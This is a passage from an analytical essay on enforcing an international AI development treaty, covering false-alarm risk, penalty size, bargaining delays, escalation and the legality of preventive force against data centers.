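A heavy penalty can do harm because it may fall on a state that has kept its promises, and governments will consider that risk before they sign. If the penalty includes force, it could start a war between nuclear powers.

### Punishing a state that complied

Let f be the chance that, at some point during the agreement, the others wrongly punish a state that has complied. That state gets R − F, the same as a cheat caught in time. If refusing to join means an open race and monitoring costs nothing, joining pays only while

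**(1 − f)C + f(R − F) ≥ R,**

so f can't exceed (C − R) / (C − R + F). With the shared payoffs this limit is 1.5 / (1.5 + F). A government facing a penalty of 1 would join even if it saw a 60 percent chance of wrongful punishment. With a penalty of 10 the limit is about 13 percent. (In Gan's payoffs no state has more than 1.8 to lose. At that level the limit is 45 percent.)

These limits are lower for governments that value mutual compliance less. A government that values it at 1.2 instead of 2.5 would tolerate only a 17 percent chance of a false alarm with a penalty of 1, and 2 percent with a penalty of 10. The governments that penalties do most to deter from cheating are therefore also the easiest to discourage from joining. A 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year adds up to 40 percent over a decade, and even a government that values compliance at 2.5 would then benefit from joining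 only if the penalty were no more than 2.25.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because complying is worth less to a state that may suffer the penalty anyway. The detection chance needed to deter cheating becomes

**q ≥ [T − C + f(C − R + F)] / (T − R + F).**

With a penalty of 1, a 10 percent chance of wrongful punishment raises the requirement from 22 to 30 percent. As the penalty grows, the requirement falls toward the chance of wrongful punishment but never below it. So no penalty can deter cheating unless the others are more likely to punish a cheat than an innocent state.

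Nobody knows how often inspectors of AI projects would be wrong. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ambiguous findings and attribution among the remaining challenges for verification, though it considers them potentially manageable. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) ends its analysis at detection and leaves open what response would deter a violator.

A rival could also cause a false alarm on purpose. Patell and Guest discuss a device that would automatically lock or destroy a country's key assets if that country launched a first strike. An enemy might forge the evidence that triggers it. They warn that the process might create room for "disastrous false positives" if nobody could halt it. The larger the penalty, the more certain a state would want to be that no rival could forge that evidence. One partial remedy is to lock the assets for a fixed period instead of destroying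 them.

### Better evidence, slower answers

Signatories could reduce false alarms by requiring more proof. Suppose one inspection team catches 60 percent of violations in time but wrongly accuses a compliant state 20 percent of the time. If two independent teams have to agree, those figures fall to 36 percent and 4 percent. With a penalty of 1, both arrangements deter cheating, but a compliant state loses an average of 0.5 to false alarms with one team and 0.1 with two. However, if half of the violations that both teams detect succeeded while the second team was still working, timely detection would fall to 18 percent, below the 25 percent needed to deter cheating.

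In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues set short deadlines, of hours and days, in the hope that states could wait for a ruling before using force. Even so, an accused state could take five days to explain itself and another to admit inspectors. If a violator needed only two weeks, those six days would use up nearly half of the time other states had to respond. The draft also allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in one country, so that states can check many suspicions before punishing anyone. A government that discovers an oversized training run on its own territory must report and halt it, which gives an honest government a way to show that the run was not a secret breakout.

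Graded responses can save some of the lost time. Inspectors could switch off the suspect chips after the first team's finding, and the signatories could hold off on the full penalty until the second team confirmed it. If a compliant state loses 0.2 from a pause, it would lose about 0.14 on average from false alarms, and a real violator would gain nothing while waiting for the second team.

Starting with a mild penalty works best at declared data centers. Inspectors can't switch off chips they haven't found, and a mild first step against a hidden project would alert the violator, who could then copy its models elsewhere. For hidden sites, signatories would have to choose between acting on weaker evidence and acting late.

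### Joining is a separate decision from obeying

A penalty has to be large enough to deter cheating but small enough that countries still benefit from joining the agreement. The table shows both limits when the other members have a 30 percent chance of catching a violation in time.

| Chance of wrongful punishment | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Largest penalty at which joining pays |
|---|---|---|
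| **0%** | 0.13 | No limit |
| **5%** | 0.46 | 28.5 |
| **10%** | 0.95 | 13.5 |
| **15%** | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| **20%** | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| **25%** | 8.3 | 4.5 |

Once the chance of wrongful punishment passes about 23 percent, no penalty can deter cheating and still leave states willing to join. With Gan's payoffs, the limit is about 15 percent, because beyond that point deterrence would require a penalty larger than anything a state has to lose. Better detection reduces the penalty needed to deter cheating and doesn't make states less willing to join. Fewer false alarms help deter cheating and also encourage states to join, so signatories should generally improve their inspections before they raise their penalties.

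Supporters of joint punishment can also make staying out less attractive. The draft on If Anyone Builds It would let only members own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. If that lowered the value of staying out from 1.0 to 0.6, a government facing a penalty of 1 would join despite a chance of wrongful punishment of up to 76 percent, instead of 60 percent. The restriction could persuade a country that imports its chips, but it gives other governments little leverage over the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, and an agreement without the United States may not be worth joining.

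### Why lasting terms are harder to settle

Governments that all want an agreement may still disagree about its terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models this in two stages. Two states first choose between two possible deals, and each can hold out for the one it prefers while both go without cooperation. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce the deal they chose.

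The second stage becomes easier when states care more about the future, because a state that cheats has more cooperation to lose. But the first stage becomes harder, because a better deal is worth more if it will last, and patient governments are more willing to wait for one.

Suppose that cooperation produces benefits of 1 a year for the states to divide. Let D be the difference between a state's shares under the two deals, c₁ and c₂ the yearly costs to each state of having no deal, and r the yearly rate at which both discount the future. If neither gives in immediately, the expected delay in years is

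**D / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − D]).**

If the choice is between a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split, and each state loses 0.1 a year without a deal, the expected delay is two years when r is 10 percent and four years when r is 5 percent. In an AI negotiation, states could spend that time racing.

Fearon's argument is about patience and lasting institutions, and his model doesn't include a separate fine, but a strong penalty would probably have a similar effect because it would make the chosen terms last. It could also make lopsided deals enforceable, since the state with the worse terms would otherwise be more tempted to cheat. The states would then have more to fight over. If the choice were between 70–30 and 30–70, the expected delay at a 10 percent discount rate would be five years instead of two. Washington and Beijing could hold out over how much compute each would keep, or whether the follower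 could catch up during a pause.

Supporters of harsh penalties have a good reply based on the same model. If states expect that nobody will enforce either deal, they have no reason to negotiate seriously, and a government may sign anything because it doesn't plan to comply. A quick agreement without penalties could therefore be worth very little. Fear of the race would also shorten the talks. If each state lost 0.5 a year without a deal instead of 0.1, the two-year delay would fall to about 13 months.

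Making the terms easier to revise also reduces the stakes. Both MIRI drafts provide for a review conference every three years. A government that can reopen the compute limits in three years has less reason to hold out over them now. But it could use the same conference to weaken the penalties.

### Triggers and the risk of war

A binding commitment is meant to make a state punish when it would rather not, which becomes dangerous if the cost of punishing turns out to be much higher than expected. Suppose a signatory has a payoff of 1.0 and would lose 2 by backing down, and a violator's threat of military retaliation raises the cost of punishing from 0.2 to 1.5. The signatory gets −0.5 if it punishes and −1.0 if it backs down, so it punishes. Without the commitment, it could have stayed out of the confrontation and kept the 1.0. If the violator has also promised its public that it will retaliate,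 the two governments may end up in a war that neither wants.

An automatic rule removes last-minute discretion, and such discretion has prevented at least one possible disaster. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the officers of the Soviet submarine B-59 had to decide whether to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov refused his consent, which Soviet procedures required, because he did not believe that the American ships were attacking.

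AI could make such judgments harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that leaders could miscalculate in a crisis if they face huge streams of AI-generated data and have little time. It also gives reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not end a rival's program, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. These reasons also make a threat of force less believable.

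A vague trigger avoids automatic escalation but encourages governments to test it. Suppose a violator takes seven small steps, each of which reduces its rival's payoff by 0.1. If responding to any one step would reduce that payoff by 0.2, the rival does better each time by not responding, but it loses 0.7 in total. A clear limit helps because the rival can treat the first small step as a breach of the whole agreement.

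Supporters think that stating the threat openly makes war less likely. Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit text can also limit how states use force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposed deterrence by sabotage, argues that such deterrence could prevent both escalation and dangerous projects if carefully maintained.

A treaty could combine the two kinds of trigger, with an exact finding automatically stopping chip exports and the use of force left to judgment. Signatories can lift a mistaken export ban after some financial loss, but they can't undo an airstrike. After the ban, a violator could still test how far the others would go, but it would have fewer chips.

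### When a right to use force becomes a pretext

A treaty that permits force can also give a government a pretext for something it already wanted to do. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee let Britain, Greece and Turkey each act alone if joint action proved impossible, but only to restore the constitutional order of Cyprus. After the Greek junta backed a coup in Cyprus in 1974, Turkey invoked the treaty and invaded. Its troops took more than a third of the island and were still there half a century later.

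Article XII of MIRI's draft treaties has stronger safeguards, including a public statement of aims and a review of every action. But a state can skip the milder steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and almost any suspected bid for superintelligence could qualify. In the version with a two-member council, the United States or China could also block a finding that it had abused the article. The review would therefore restrain smaller countries much more than the two most able to use force. Excluding the acting state from the vote would help, but both governments may refuse.

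### Is preventive force lawful?

The UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against other states. The two main exceptions are self-defense and action that the Security Council authorizes. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about whether this lets states strike first. *Predictive Defense Systems and Pre-Emptive Strikes under International Law* explains that the text seems to require an actual attack, but that states have increasingly interpreted it to cover some threats before an attack happens.

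The American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026 has intensified this dispute. Kılıç (2026), in *Contra Legem Savaş Doktrini*, takes the strict view. He cites two judgments of the International Court of Justice, from 1986 and 2003, for the rule that self-defense must respond to a grave and direct armed attack and be necessary and proportionate. A state that defends another also needs a request from the victim.

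Many lawyers would accept a strike to stop an imminent attack. However, the law professor Chris Gevers says in the Mail & Guardian's *Khamenei killing puts limits of self-defence under UN Charter to the test* (2026) that dangerous capabilities alone do not justify one. If they did, he argues, each state would decide for itself when the Charter applied. Krstarica's *Stručnjaci ocenjuju da je bombardovanje Irana nezakonito* reports Professor Susan Breau's view that scholars are divided over what counts as an imminent threat.

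Some defenders of the war read the right of self-defense more broadly. Grunstein, in *War against Iran*, argues that it includes preemptive strikes, citing the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, and that a state already in a long conflict does not need to face a new imminent threat before each phase. Finucane, a former State Department attorney, disagrees in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026). He finds that the American letter to the Security Council identified no legal basis for the attack.

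An attack on a data center would be difficult to justify under either the strict view or the usual test of imminence. Training a powerful model creates a capability, but its owner may have no plan to attack anyone. If the danger is that the owner will lose control, there may be no human attacker. Article XII applies the requirement of imminence to the project rather than to an attack. Supporters can reply that it may be too late to stop a superintelligence by the time it threatens anyone directly. This is a serious argument for changing the law, but the change would let states strike on the basis of the kind of prediction that Gevers warns about.

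Signatories can't solve this problem by agreeing among themselves. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it. Signatories to MIRI's agreement could promise not to retaliate against one another's Protective Actions, but a non-member would keep its right to defend itself. Even among members, the UN Charter prevails over conflicting treaties. A treaty is also void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may not depart, and Kılıç and many other lawyers consider the ban on force such a norm.

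Members might have a better legal case for using force against each other, because they would have consented in advance. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the Union intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Lawyers still dispute whether such consent can replace the Security Council's approval.

Enforcing a chip embargo at sea could create further legal disputes with countries that had no part in the violation. In *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter*, Finucane and Ingber (2026) conclude that American attacks on neutral ships during the blockade of Iran point to violations of the Charter against four countries.

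The Security Council offers the clearest lawful route. Its binding decisions apply to every UN member, including those that haven't signed the AI treaty, and it can authorize force. But the United States and China could each veto action against itself, so this route is mainly useful against other countries. Supporters have a stronger legal position if they use measures short of force. A state generally doesn't need to claim self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter to stop selling chips, although trade agreements may limit what it can do.

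### Making compliance safe

A threat deters a state only if that state expects to be safer by complying. A government that thinks the others will punish or dominate it anyway has little to lose by cheating. In the formula for false alarms, f, the chance of being punished despite complying, can include deliberate mistreatment as well as mistakes. If the penalty is 1 and f is 40 percent, deterrence requires a 53 percent chance of detection.

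Governments have reason to worry that complying with an agreement will not protect them. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs in 2003, and in 2011 a NATO air campaign helped rebels overthrow its leader. North Korea publicly cited Libya's fate as a reason to keep its own weapons. The United States reimposed sanctions on Iran even though Iran was complying with the nuclear deal.

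The strongest signatory will find it hardest to reassure the others. Patell and Guest study an American pledge of restraint meant to keep a rival from attacking first, but a state that gave up its own AI program under a treaty would need a similar promise.

In the model, a rival first decides whether to attack. If it doesn't, the stronger state gains overwhelming power and can exploit the rival for a gain of V, but loses m by doing so if it has promised restraint. An aggressive government keeps that promise only if m is at least V. Sunk costs don't help, because an aggressive government would willingly incur them to avoid an attack and then dominate its rival.

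Since V could be enormous, Patell and Guest also consider ways to remove the option of attacking. States could build AI systems that lack the abilities an attack requires or that reliably refuse to help with one. They could also build "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Rivals would need to know that the constraint was real, that it covered enough of the arsenal, and that nobody could trigger the weapon by faking an attack. A weapon that works only inside a certain area would be simpler, because it has to detect only its own location. None of these options is ready, and making AI systems reliably refuse certain requests is still an unsolved problem.

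More familiar measures are weaker but could begin sooner. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their AI models should behave. A president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could require consultation before a first strike. The wording of that requirement would matter, since a 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations lasting more than a week, which might exclude a very fast attack using AI.

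Patell and Guest doubt that any one measure would be enough, but they think several together might be, because rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival would lose 10 if it were dominated and 2 if it fought a preventive war. It would attack only if it thought the chance of domination was above 20 percent. If it sees a 50 percent chance that AI can provide the power to dominate, a 60 percent chance that the United States will get that power, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would exploit it, the chance of domination is 15 percent, and the rival holds back. If it were certain of the first two, the chance would be 50 percent, and the United States would have to do far more to reassure it.

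Joint punishment also needs a clear end. Under Article XII, Protective Actions stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activities have ceased. A violator that knows how to end its punishment has a reason to shut its project down, but if it can rejoin the agreement too easily, the punishment does little to deter cheating. Signatories could require the violator to surrender the chips it misused and accept closer inspections, then lift the remaining sanctions once inspectors confirm it has done both.
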